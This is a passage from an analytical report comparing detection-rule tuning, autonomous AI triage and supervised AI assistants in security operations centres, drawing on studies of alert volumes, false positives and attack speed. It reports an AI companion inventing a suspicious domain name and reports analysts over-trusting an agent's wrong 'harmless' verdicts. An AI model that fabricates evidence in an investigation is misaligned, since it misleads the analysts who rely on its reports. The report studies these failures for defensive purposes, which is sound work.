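The agent saves more time because it works on all 1,000 alerts, while tuning affects only 600. But the agent's figure is correct only if nobody checks the alerts it closes. If an analyst spends four minutes reviewing each of the 900, the review takes 60 hours and the saving falls to 90 hours, the same as from tuning.

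Tuning also takes little time in this example. If an engineer needs a full week to repair and test each rule, the three rules take 120 hours, which the SOC recovers in less than two days.

These hours measure work removed from the queue, which may differ from the hours analysts actually worked. At this pace, a team of ten can examine at most 480 alerts a day, so it would have left 520 unread before tuning. After tuning, 460 alerts a day remain, and the team could just about read them all if it did nothing else. For this SOC, tuning three rules would remove most of the overload that seemed to make AI necessary.

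The result depends heavily on how many of the alerts come from a few rules. If the three noisiest rules produced only 100 of the 1,000 alerts, the same repairs would save 15 hours a day, and the team would still be far behind.

### What a narrower rule can miss

Suppose one of the three noisy rules watches for programs that load a Windows component for handling shadow copies, the snapshots a computer can use to restore lost files. Backup software does this every day, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's files. To stop the false alarms, an engineer adds an exclusion for any program called "backup.exe". An intruder who gives the ransomware that name can now run it without triggering the rule.

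The engineer could instead exclude the backup program by its full path in a protected folder. This exclusion silences the same false alarms but is much harder to exploit, because the intruder would need administrator rights to put anything in that folder.

The rule is real, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces its history in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy. The rule has acquired 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force. The other three disappeared only because someone respelled them. For 15 months, each exclusion named a particular program. Then, in October 2022, the maintainer excluded everything in Windows' "Program Files" folders and left a comment asking users to replace the folders with the exact applications they had. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

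Across the whole collection, maintainers added 5.4 exclusions for every one they withdrew, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An intruder without special rights could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because engineers usually review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. They did not test that explanation. They also studied a shared collection, so a SOC that reviews its own copy may do better.

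A rule can be too narrow even if it has no exclusions. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) examined 292 widely used rules from the same collection and reported ways to fully evade 110 of them and partly evade another 19. An AI triage agent that only investigates alerts cannot make up for this, because a successful evasion produces no alert.

The usual measures of triage would also reveal little of the damage. Suppose ten attacks a year set off alerts and triage escalates eight. If a new exclusion silences one of those eight, triage escalates seven out of nine, and its recall falls only from 80% to 78%. But the SOC now catches seven of the ten attacks, or 70%. A fair comparison of tuning with AI triage therefore has to count every attack, including those that no longer raise an alert.

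Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving exclusions an expiry date and reviewing the most dangerous first. Of the file-based exclusions, 657 (12.3%) are both broad and open to any intruder, which is a manageable number to review for a collection of that size.

### Barros's reply

Augusto Barros, a product manager at Prophet Security, replied to advocates of tuning in July 2026. In *“Just Tune Your Detections” Misses What's Actually Changing*, he agrees that every SOC should tune its rules. Prophet had already published a guide to doing so, *Alert Tuning Best Practices for Security Operations (SOC)* (Oviatt, 2025). But Barros objects that tuning treats analysts' limited time as fixed.

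Barros uses the earlier case for looser rules to argue against tuning. Barros argues that engineers narrowed their rules because analysts were scarce. They often had to combine several sources of data before raising an alert, which is partly why SOCs gathered all their logs in a SIEM. Each cut in false positives also raised the risk of missing an attack. If software can investigate each alert and gather the other data, a rule only needs to flag that something might be wrong. Barros would therefore "optimize detection for recall, and investigation for precision".

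The tuning camp's own evidence gives this some support. Teuwen and colleagues found that rules written to match a wider range of similar threats created significantly more work in three of the six groups they studied. An engineer who wants fewer alerts will be tempted to narrow those rules.

But much tuning doesn't require this sacrifice. Limiting the ColdFusion rule to servers that run ColdFusion doesn't make it miss any successful attacks on ColdFusion, and grouping 1,000 duplicate alerts loses no information if the logs keep the details. Barros's objection applies to narrowing a rule that could have caught something, but hardly applies to repairing a faulty one.

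Looser rules also depend more on the agent's judgement. In the earlier hypothetical, a strict rule catches six of ten attacks and a looser one catches nine. If analysts recognise all six, the agent must recognise at least seven of the nine for the SOC to be better off.

Cost also limits how many alerts a SOC can investigate, although Barros writes that automation largely removes the concern about that number. Prophet Security's *Detection Engineering in an AI-Driven SOC* (2026) advises customers to repair or retire rules that produce little of value, because most sellers charge for investigations. The same article lists as an open question whether rules should become simpler or do more of the analysis themselves. Barros answered that question four months later without new data, and the answer would suit a company that sells investigations.

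### Whether the two remedies compete

For a single kind of alert, a SOC may have to choose between tuning the rule and using an agent, as users of Microsoft's agent do. Both also come out of the same budget, and an agent can weaken the motive for tuning. Analysts complain about a rule that wastes their time, but if an agent closes the rule's 200 alerts a day, perhaps only the person paying for the agent will complain.

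Fixing detection rules and using AI triage can also help each other. An agent that investigates every alert leaves a record of which rules keep flagging harmless activity, and both Lopes and Prophet want engineers to use that record to improve the rules. Lopes estimates that getting the basics in order takes about a year, and would introduce AI before then. The SOC would run the agent in shadow mode, where it investigates a sample of alerts but nobody acts on its verdicts. Engineers would then start by fixing the rules that generate the most pointless investigations.

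Engineers should still check those verdicts before changing a rule. If an agent repeatedly mistakes an intruder's tool for backup software and an engineer adds an exclusion based on that mistake, the SOC will stop receiving the alerts that could have exposed the intruder.

The right order for a particular SOC depends on the kind of fact its analysts use to close alerts. The SOC could randomly sample alerts from the rules that take the most time, and record which fact settled each one and where the analyst found it. If the fact was in the log record, such as the full path of a backup program, an engineer can write it into the rule. If it was in another system, such as an approved maintenance request, a playbook can look it up. Lopes would also have the playbook ask an employee's manager or colleague about unusual activity, but close the alert only if an independent record supports the answer.

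Some alerts will still require several searches and a judgement about how the results fit together, as when the Toronto login led to a new forwarding rule in the employee's mailbox. Neither detection rules nor playbooks handle such alerts well. If they take up most of the analysts' time, the SOC has good reason to try an agent now. If analysts spend most of their time looking up facts already in the logs, the SOC should tune its detection rules first, and replay past attacks and variants of them to check that the new rules still fire.

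## The case for AI as an assistant under human supervision

For alerts that need several searches and some judgement, the third camp would let AI investigate but have a person make any decision that could do serious damage if wrong. For the Toronto login, the AI would find the rented server and the new forwarding rule, and an analyst would decide whether to lock the employee's account.

This view is popular among people who work in SOCs. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All had used language models, and most preferred an assistant to an autonomous system.

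### Why people would keep the decisions

One reason for human supervision is accountability. A chief information security officer asked Thurner and colleagues who would answer for a language model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. The officer said that a customer who has lost files to ransomware will want someone to take responsibility.

The accountability argument requires a named person to answer for the outcome, but that person need not read every alert. Managers already answer for firewalls and SOAR playbooks that act unattended. An analyst who approves hundreds of verdicts a day without time to check them adds little beyond a record of who approved them.

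People also have knowledge about their organisation that the AI lacks. One manager's language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, found something similar with an AI companion they built for a university SOC. It gave uncertain assessments of 15 alerts for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed all 15 as harmless because they knew students often set up such tunnels.

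Much of this knowledge could go into a rule or the AI's instructions once someone writes it down. The university's analysts could edit the companion's instructions themselves. People still have the advantage on facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as the installation of the new security tool that baffled staff at one SOC in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews.

A third reason is the harm a wrong containment action can do. The manager with the backup problem feared that an AI would block a business partner's domain or disconnect a critical server. An analyst in the same study thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both have a point, because the harm depends on the action. If software ends the Toronto session, a legitimate employee only has to log in again, so it could reasonably do this alone, but disconnecting a payroll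 server could stop everyone's wages. Tsegai and colleagues also recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

Few organisations appear to let AI act alone. In a 2026 survey by Darktrace, 14% of respondents allowed AI to act without human approval. As a vendor, Darktrace would benefit if autonomy looked normal, so it had little reason to understate the share. The figure shows only what organisations permit, not how well it works.

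Finally, a SOC needs staff who can tell when the AI is wrong, and some interviewees thought only experts could do that reliably. Analysts who stop making decisions may lose the expertise they need to check the AI.

### What practitioners write on Reddit

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* examines what security practitioners tell each other about language models. Nath, Huang and colleagues presented the paper in August 2026 at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security.

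The researchers searched nine Reddit forums for phrases such as "SOC AI" and found 1,310 threads. A language model sorted the threads by relevance, and the researchers checked samples of its work, then reviewed every thread it had marked as relevant. This left 76 threads containing 1,703 posts. The researchers read all the posts and kept 892, written between December 2022 and September 2025. All but 29 of these came from r/cybersecurity.

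They then labelled each post with the tools, uses and opinions it mentioned. They started with categories from an earlier interview study and added others as they read. Two people labelled batches of posts independently and refined the definitions over eight rounds, until they agreed closely on every label. One of them labelled the remaining 1,278 posts alone.

People on this forum discussed AI triage more than they used it. Triage and incident response came up in 43% of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, writing scripts and search queries in 27%, and reports and other documents in 26%. Among posts by people who had adopted the tools, only 18% mentioned triage and response, while 28% mentioned scripts and queries and 26% mentioned documents.

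Most who did use AI for triage kept a person involved. Some tested their ideas on a language model during an investigation, and others had it propose a verdict for approval. A few let it resolve low-impact alerts and escalate anything unusual. Only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of routine work with almost no human involvement.

Opinions depended heavily on which aspect of the tools people were discussing:

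| Aspect | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

People complained that language models invented evidence and gave unpredictable answers. They also worried about leaking confidential data and attackers manipulating the AI. Checking the output could use up the time saved. One person whose employer had replaced its SOAR software with an AI-driven system reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as handling incidents. Others blamed exaggerated sales claims or said their employer blocked public chatbots. Some thought ordinary automation already did the job more cheaply.

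Practitioners overwhelmingly rejected the idea that SOCs would soon run without people. They expected people to keep handling complex investigations, supervising AI and bearing legal responsibility. Many did expect AI to reduce the number of entry-level jobs, and one predicted that total headcount could fall by 15–20%. Another said their company had dismissed all eight of its tier-1 analysts, mostly because of SOAR playbooks, which already handled nearly everything. An AI tool later took over the remaining work of reviewing phishing reports.

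A forum sample is good for finding the range of uses and worries, including some that people might not admit to an employer or a vendor, but it cannot show how common they are. The percentages are shares of posts rather than of people or organisations, and one busy thread can supply many of those posts. Nath and colleagues could not verify that the writers worked in security, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners.

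The posts' complaints about reliability may also be partly out of date, because AI models have improved greatly since September 2025. Use was already growing. Among posts about adoption, the share from active users rose from 27% to 58% between the last two periods the researchers compared. The earlier period had only 26 such posts, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

### What analysts ask a language model to do

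*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which sells managed detection and response. Three researchers labelled each query by its wording, subject and purpose, and grouped related queries into conversations.

About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, typically what a particular command did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% were about code. Analysts usually wanted quick help. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three-quarters had only two or three.

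Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and explanations so they can decide for themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that supported the research with eSentire, also describes language models as decision-support tools.

The 4% figure is weak evidence of that preference, because this model lacked information it needed to give verdicts. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not look up who had run it or what happened next. It also often pointed out suspicious behaviour in its explanations, so an analyst could get an opinion without asking for one.

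Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether anyone worked faster.

The university's AI companion is a better test, because it could search the SOC's own systems and ended each report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read data but could not close tickets or disable accounts. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They used at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. So they relied on its investigation more than on its judgement, as supporters of supervised AI would hope.

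### Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

Banstola and colleagues take the changed verdicts as a sign that the analysts did not trust the companion blindly. One analyst also asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and found that the companion had made it up.

But the analysts made 34 verdicts less serious and only two more serious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the companion's verdicts that an alert was harmless. Nobody checked those verdicts independently, so they may all have been right, but the study gives no example of an analyst catching a real attack that the companion had called harmless.

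The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code for vulnerabilities, distinguishes between two resulting errors: people may follow incorrect advice, or they may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst who approves a wrong decision to close an alert could be making both errors.

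Microsoft has tested AI assistance on security analysts, using the phishing agent it sells. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without them. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order of priority but not its verdicts. The agent had judged all the collected emails correctly, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with wrong ones and gave plausible reasons for them.

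When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The verdicts did help with harmless emails. Analysts who saw a correct verdict wrongly flagged 14% of these, compared with 35% in the control group.

Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and 50 of them are attacks, which is the error rate Bono told participants to expect. The trial's percentages would give these results:

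| Who reviews the 1,000 emails | Attacks still missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts who do not see it | about 9 | about 333 |

Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent classifies as harmless brings little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes them without review. Yet in this example, even biased reviewers catch 27 of the 50 attacks. Whether that justifies reading 1,000 emails depends on how much harm those attacks would do.

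The exact percentages are uncertain because each analyst saw only one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict, and the two groups saw their emails in different orders. The agent had originally classified the mislabelled emails correctly, so the attacks it misses in practice may be harder for people to spot too. The trial also covered only phishing emails, which need less investigation than many other alerts.

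Bono emphasises that the analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts of malicious activity. The trial found no clear difference between the groups on the agent's false alarms. The analysts trusted the agent too much when it classified activity as harmless, which is when a SOC most needs a sceptical reviewer.

Thurner and colleagues asked the practitioners they interviewed to rate five risks of using language models, and over-reliance came out highest in almost every interview. The researchers chose the five, so the ranking does not cover every risk. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the output. A SOC manager said the habit could develop when the AI works well for a while and someone skips a review because it is easier, then skips another.

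The interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise, among other causes. These are also common reasons for buying AI, so the SOCs that most need its help may be the least able to supervise it. Some also thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI. That would weaken the accountability that human approval is supposed to provide.

### Making supervision work

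Asking the AI to explain itself may not be enough. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone.

At first, the university SOC's AI companion reported search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then made the results easier to check by having it attach screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not fabricate. The analysts went on to use it on another 105 tickets.

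But a screenshot can confirm only the evidence that the AI collected. If the AI closes the Toronto alert after finding that the address belongs to a VPN, a screenshot of that result will look convincing, but it won't show that the AI never checked the mailbox, where the forwarding rule was. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of the searches that this kind of alert requires, and must check whether the AI skipped any. The AI cannot be left to do this check itself, because Tsegai and colleagues found that an agent reviewing its work in the same context can add new errors.

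*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely on AI less if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. In a SOC, this would mean investigating each alert twice, which would remove most of the time saved by using AI. A SOC could require an independent decision first only for a random sample of the alerts the AI marks for closure, and for every containment action that would be hard to reverse. The rest would get a quick review or none. This resembles the blind review of an agent's verdicts that Chuvakin favours, so in practice the middle view and the case for automated triage may differ mainly in how many alerts people check.

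### Junior posts and the next generation of supervisors

Tier-1 analysts do much of the work that AI could take over, and they learn by doing it. Nath and colleagues point out that supervising AI takes experience, but automating entry-level work removes the usual way to get it. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately and may not notice the shortage of senior analysts until years later.

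Gartner forecasts that dependence on AI and automation will erode SOC teams' basic skills, but the evidence so far is mostly indirect. One analyst in the interviews compared the risk to people forgetting how to read a paper map. Near the end of the study at the university, an analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

In Bono's trial, analysts with no more than a year's experience caught about eight or nine percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono thinks this is probably because juniors spend more time on reported phishing emails in their daily work. If so, the skill depends on recent practice, and senior analysts who only review an AI's verdicts could lose it too.

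AI can also help people learn. A company in Thurner and colleagues' study used a language model to create training material for new staff, and its security chief said they now learned the job much faster. At another company, juniors could ask an AI system questions instead of interrupting senior colleagues. Neither example shows whether the juniors became better at investigating alerts without help.

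The university SOC gave the companion only to analysts its managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. This rule was intended to reduce the risk of analysts missing the companion's mistakes. It also meant that new analysts first learned to investigate alerts by hand.

A SOC that relies on AI can keep some of that practice by setting aside alerts for juniors to investigate before they see the AI's verdict. If it sets aside 5% of 1,000 daily alerts and each takes ten minutes, the work takes just over eight hours, about one analyst's shift. A senior analyst can then examine the cases where the junior and the AI disagree, which trains the junior and may catch attacks the AI would have missed.

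## Whether alert volume and attack speed exceed what people can handle

All three camps accept that SOCs are under pressure, but most of the numbers they cite come from surveys. Few SOCs publish counts from their own systems. The supercomputing centre in Illinois is an exception, because it let Yang and colleagues analyse more than four years of its network alerts.

### The alerts one SOC received

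The centre has more than 17,000 users and a SOC of nine people. Between April 2018 and July 2022, its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts. The true total was higher, because this count excludes alerts from individual machines and from the centre's commercial security tools, which the researchers could not access.

The tool averaged about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The earlier average was higher partly because a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had scanned the SOC heavily in early 2018. By the second period, the SOC had also improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocked the source of certain alerts. The router dealt with 45% of the 25,000 daily alerts, which left about 13,800. If all nine staff had spent eight hours a day reading those, they would have had 19 seconds for each.

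Yang and colleagues then worked out what had caused the 14.4 million alerts of the second period:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |

The 0.01% is 1,114 alerts, which came from only three attacks. One attack set off 1,101 of them, another set off 12, and the third set off a single alert on a day when the SOC received 24,921. The share of alerts linked to attacks is therefore a poor measure of how hard each attack was to spot.

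Many of the benign triggers had simple causes. About 2.6 million alerts, or 18% of the total, were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to record something. Another 2.7 million came from outside testers the centre had hired to probe its defences, and another 1.4 million concerned websites the centre hosted for other organisations.

The researchers and two SOC analysts needed a great deal of manual work to find these causes, because the SOC had not documented them all. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router.

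Judging by the published counts, about 7,800 of the 13,800 alerts left each day were benign triggers with a cause the researchers could identify. Excluding them would have more than halved the queue, but the nine staff would still have had only 44 seconds for each of the other 5,900 or so. This SOC therefore could not have examined every alert by hand, even with much better rules.

The SOC left some alerts unexplained, but there is no known case in which it overlooked the alerts about a successful attack until someone else reported it. Of the 11 successful attacks discovered in the period, the SOC found seven through its network alerts. Users or other parties reported the other four, which those alerts could not have revealed. There may also have been attacks that nobody discovered, and some of the unexplained alerts could belong to one.

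Software can also sort alerts without investigating each one. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day, and all three attacks from the second period stood out. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It picked out all 592 attacks in their evaluation, with two false positives. A SOC that receives thousands of alerts a day may therefore have far fewer decisions to make if it groups and ranks them well.

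Researchers anywhere in the world can connect to parts of the Illinois network, so it attracts more scanning than a company network behind a strict firewall, and suspicious logins are harder to tell from normal ones. Its alert counts are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary company receives.

### What practitioners mean by a false positive

The 99% in the title of *99% False Positives* may be the most quoted number in this debate. It came from a single analyst, who told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them.

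Before their interviews, the researchers surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming and four did not. But they were evenly split on whether those systems were inadequate at detecting attacks. The researchers used the interviews partly to find out why people complained so much about false positives without condemning the tools.

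Most of the "false positives" were benign triggers, like the alerts about old versions of Java. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% mostly reflects activity that organisations choose to tolerate and does not measure how badly the tools perform.

A vendor can repair a faulty rule for all its customers at once, but benign triggers have to be handled separately for each organisation.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. Five of the seven SOCs were in Britain, and five served outside customers. But Yang and colleagues' data support the study's main finding, since benign triggers were the largest category at the Illinois centre too.

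The false-positive rate for the same Illinois alerts also varies widely with the definition used. It is 99.99% if only successful attacks count as real, and about 73% if failed attempts count too and all the unexplained alerts are assumed to be harmless. If only alerts with a proven harmless cause count as false, the rate is 49%.

### Why published alert counts disagree

In 2024, Chuvakin used an AI agent to collect statistics on alert fatigue. In a post on Security Boulevard, he called much of what he found "befuddling, conflicting and useless". He could conclude only that teams feel overwhelmed and often consider most of their alerts false. He did not know whether false positives had become more common over 25 years, and asked readers to send any data they had.

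Vectra's 2026 survey report gives an average of 2,992 alerts a day. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* gives earlier averages of 4,484 for 2023 and 3,832 for 2025. Techzine dates the 3,832 to 2024 and the 2,992 to 2025, apparently because it uses the year of the data, while Vectra uses the year of the report. Corelight, which sells network monitoring, says the average SOC receives around 10,000.

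| Alerts a day | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 134,700 | Yang and colleagues | Alerts from one network tool, 2018–2020 |
| 25,000 | Yang and colleagues | Alerts from the same tool, 2020–2022 |
| 13,800 | Yang and colleagues | The 25,000, less those handled automatically |
| About 10,000 | Corelight | Alerts at an "average" SOC |
| 4,484, then 3,832, then 2,992 | Vectra AI | Average of survey answers |

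Some of this variation reflects real differences in organisations' size and tools, but people also count different things. Practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues used "alert" for the output of a single security tool and "alarm" for what a SIEM produces after linking several alerts. A respondent who counts alerts will report a much larger number than a colleague in the same SOC who counts alarms.

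Grouping also changes the alert count. The Illinois monitoring tool summarises a scan of 200 machines as one alert. Yang and colleagues used connection logs to split these summaries into one alert per target, which raised the count from 14.4 million to 49.5 million for the same network activity.

Vectra's series is puzzling as evidence of overload, because the number of alerts analysts dealt with fell along with the number they received. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* describes the survey behind the figure of 4,484 alerts a day, in which analysts could not deal with 67% of their alerts. The shares for the next two figures were 62% and 63%. These numbers imply that the average organisation dealt with about 1,480 alerts a day, then 1,460, then 1,110.

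If a fixed shortage of analysts were the cause, the share of unaddressed alerts should have fallen with the number of alerts. SOCs that still handled 1,460 alerts a day would have left only about 51% of 2,992 unaddressed. Techzine reports that the time spent on triage did not fall either. The remaining alerts may have been harder to triage, or each survey may have reached different kinds of organisations. Respondents may also have been estimating how far behind they felt, which would keep the share near two-thirds whatever the volume.

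Another survey, by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia, found that 42% of alerts are never investigated, according to Vectra AI. Wording may again partly explain the difference from 63%, since a playbook can address an alert that no one has investigated.

### How survey answers become false-positive rates

In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. Respondents could select as many challenges as they liked. Data volume came next at 60%, and 59% chose a lack of skilled staff.

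False positives were therefore the most common answer. Vectra AI reports this as 73% of security teams naming them as their "top detection challenge", and Secure.com's *What Percentage of SOC Alerts Are False Positives* reports it as their "number one" challenge. But respondents were not asked to rank the challenges, so the 73% could include people who ticked every box and considered false positives the least of their problems.

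A reader could easily go one step further and take 73% as the share of alerts that are false. The same survey makes that very unlikely. It also asked how often people encountered false positives, in bands:

| How often respondents encountered false positives | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 41–80% | 42% |
| 15–40% | 30% |
| Less than 15% | 8% |
| Never | 1% |

If the bands are shares of alerts, the average respondent's rate is between 38% and 67%. The upper figure assumes that everyone is at the top of their band, so the average could not reach 73%. These are also estimates from about 300 people in a survey sponsored by the security company Rapid7, not counts of alerts.

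Something similar may have happened to another common figure. Secure.com, which sells an AI product for SOCs, says that between 46% and 83% of alerts are false positives. The 46% comes from the Microsoft and Omdia survey. For the upper end, Secure.com cites "Devo and others", but the figure it quotes from the software company Devo is 53%. A figure of 83% appears in Chuvakin's collection of statistics as the share of analysts "reporting that alerts are false positives and not worth their time". If the upper figure came from there, a percentage of analysts has been misreported as a percentage of alerts.

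The published averages are too loosely defined to show whether an organisation has a problem, but it can work out its own rate from its closed cases.

### How quickly intruders move

A SOC that reviews every alert may still do so too late. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and investigates intrusions, puts the average breakout time for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year, the figure Fuchs uses. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, also says attacks have accelerated by a factor of four.

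The 29-minute average breakout time can include only intruders who reached a second machine. If a SOC stops someone on the first machine, that intrusion has no breakout time, so it doesn't affect the average. The figure also leaves out state espionage groups, which often have reasons to move slowly.

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google Cloud's investigation business, instead measures dwell time, or how long intruders are in a network before anyone detects them. The median in its 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false pretences.

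The two findings are compatible, since an intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then stay for weeks. But the findings point to different weaknesses. A two-hour wait in the queue matters a great deal against the average criminal breakout, but hardly at all against an intrusion that lasts 122 days.

Many long intrusions also give a triage agent nothing to investigate. Mandiant attributes part of the increase in dwell time to intruders who hide on devices such as VPN gateways and routers, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that intruders hide on such devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder they may have no record of how the intrusion began.

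Victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of all Mandiant's investigations. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell them 44% of the time, generally because they wanted to be paid.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Mandiant reports that the median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs its partner's tools during the break-in, and the partner can use them whenever it likes. Defenders may therefore have longer than 22 seconds to remove the tools, provided they take the first alert seriously. That alert is often a minor one, about a fake browser update or a malicious advertisement, and Mandiant advises SOCs to treat such alerts as urgent.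 This supports the argument for investigating low-severity alerts, although Mandiant does not say how many of them lead to a hand-off.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

CrowdStrike reports that attackers who use AI were 89% more active in 2025 than the year before. The figure includes everything those groups did, even work they could have done without AI. Most of CrowdStrike's examples show AI doing particular tasks. The Russian group Fancy Bear used malware that called a language model to automate reconnaissance and collect documents. A criminal group used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster and erase the evidence. Mandiant investigated a program called QUIETVAULT that used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for more credentials.

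Kutscher (2026), Mandiant's head of consulting, nevertheless writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the company does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. Since Google sells AI for security work, it had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

That judgement covers 2025, and attackers have adopted better models since. The 2026 Threat Hunting Report (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes AI as embedded across attackers' operations in the first half of the year. In that period, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on software flaws with a published demonstration came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. CrowdStrike also found that detections set off by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. This growth rate does not measure how common such detections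 are, but if it continues, SOCs will face more activity at machine speed.

In the fastest theft in the August report, the criminal group Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. The theft may not have needed AI. CrowdStrike lists it among attacks that abuse trusted logins and does not attribute its speed to AI. A person with a stolen account that opens many of a company's online services can steal data too quickly for an analyst who checks the alert queue every half hour.

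### Which delays faster triage can shorten

In one of the Illinois attacks, most of the delay in stopping the intruder came after the first alert. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later the intruder downloaded three files and began using the server to scan other computers, which set off the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11.

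| Interval | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to first alert | 2 minutes | Better detection |
| First alert to cutting off the server | 3 hours 27 minutes | Faster triage and permission to act |
| Cutting off the server to confirming that a file was malicious | About 1 hour | Faster investigation |
| Cutting off the server to copying it for forensic work | 43 days | Quicker help from other teams |

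An AI triage agent could have made a real difference to the second interval. If it had taken three minutes to investigate and been allowed to disconnect the server, the intruder would have lost more than three hours, which they spent scanning and making thousands of attempts to guess passwords on outside machines. The agent would not have stopped the downloads, which had already happened.

This kind of gain seems most likely at night. The Illinois SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people on duty outside working hours. Over two decades, more of its recorded attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. Attackers may not have chosen these hours deliberately, since some probably work in other time zones.

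A simple rule, with no language model, might also have helped that night. The average machine at the centre set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, while this server set off 1,100. A rule that paged someone when any machine passed a few hundred alerts would have fired long before 7:11.

Other SOCs also report slow responses. In Lemon's survey, 43% of respondents said they typically contained or at least scoped a confirmed threat within minutes or seconds of detecting it, while 51% took hours or days. An intruder moving at the average speed CrowdStrike reports would reach a second machine before most of the slower group had contained or scoped the threat. Only 13% had fully integrated automated response, down from 16%, which Lemon attributes to caution about false positives and disruption.

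Even an agent with permission to act may be too slow to stop the fastest attacks. If the first alert comes two minutes after the break-in and thieves begin copying data at four minutes, an agent that needs three minutes to respond will finish a minute after the copying starts. Only controls already in place, such as stronger login checks or limits on what one account can download, would prevent the loss entirely.

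### Whether overload has caused breaches

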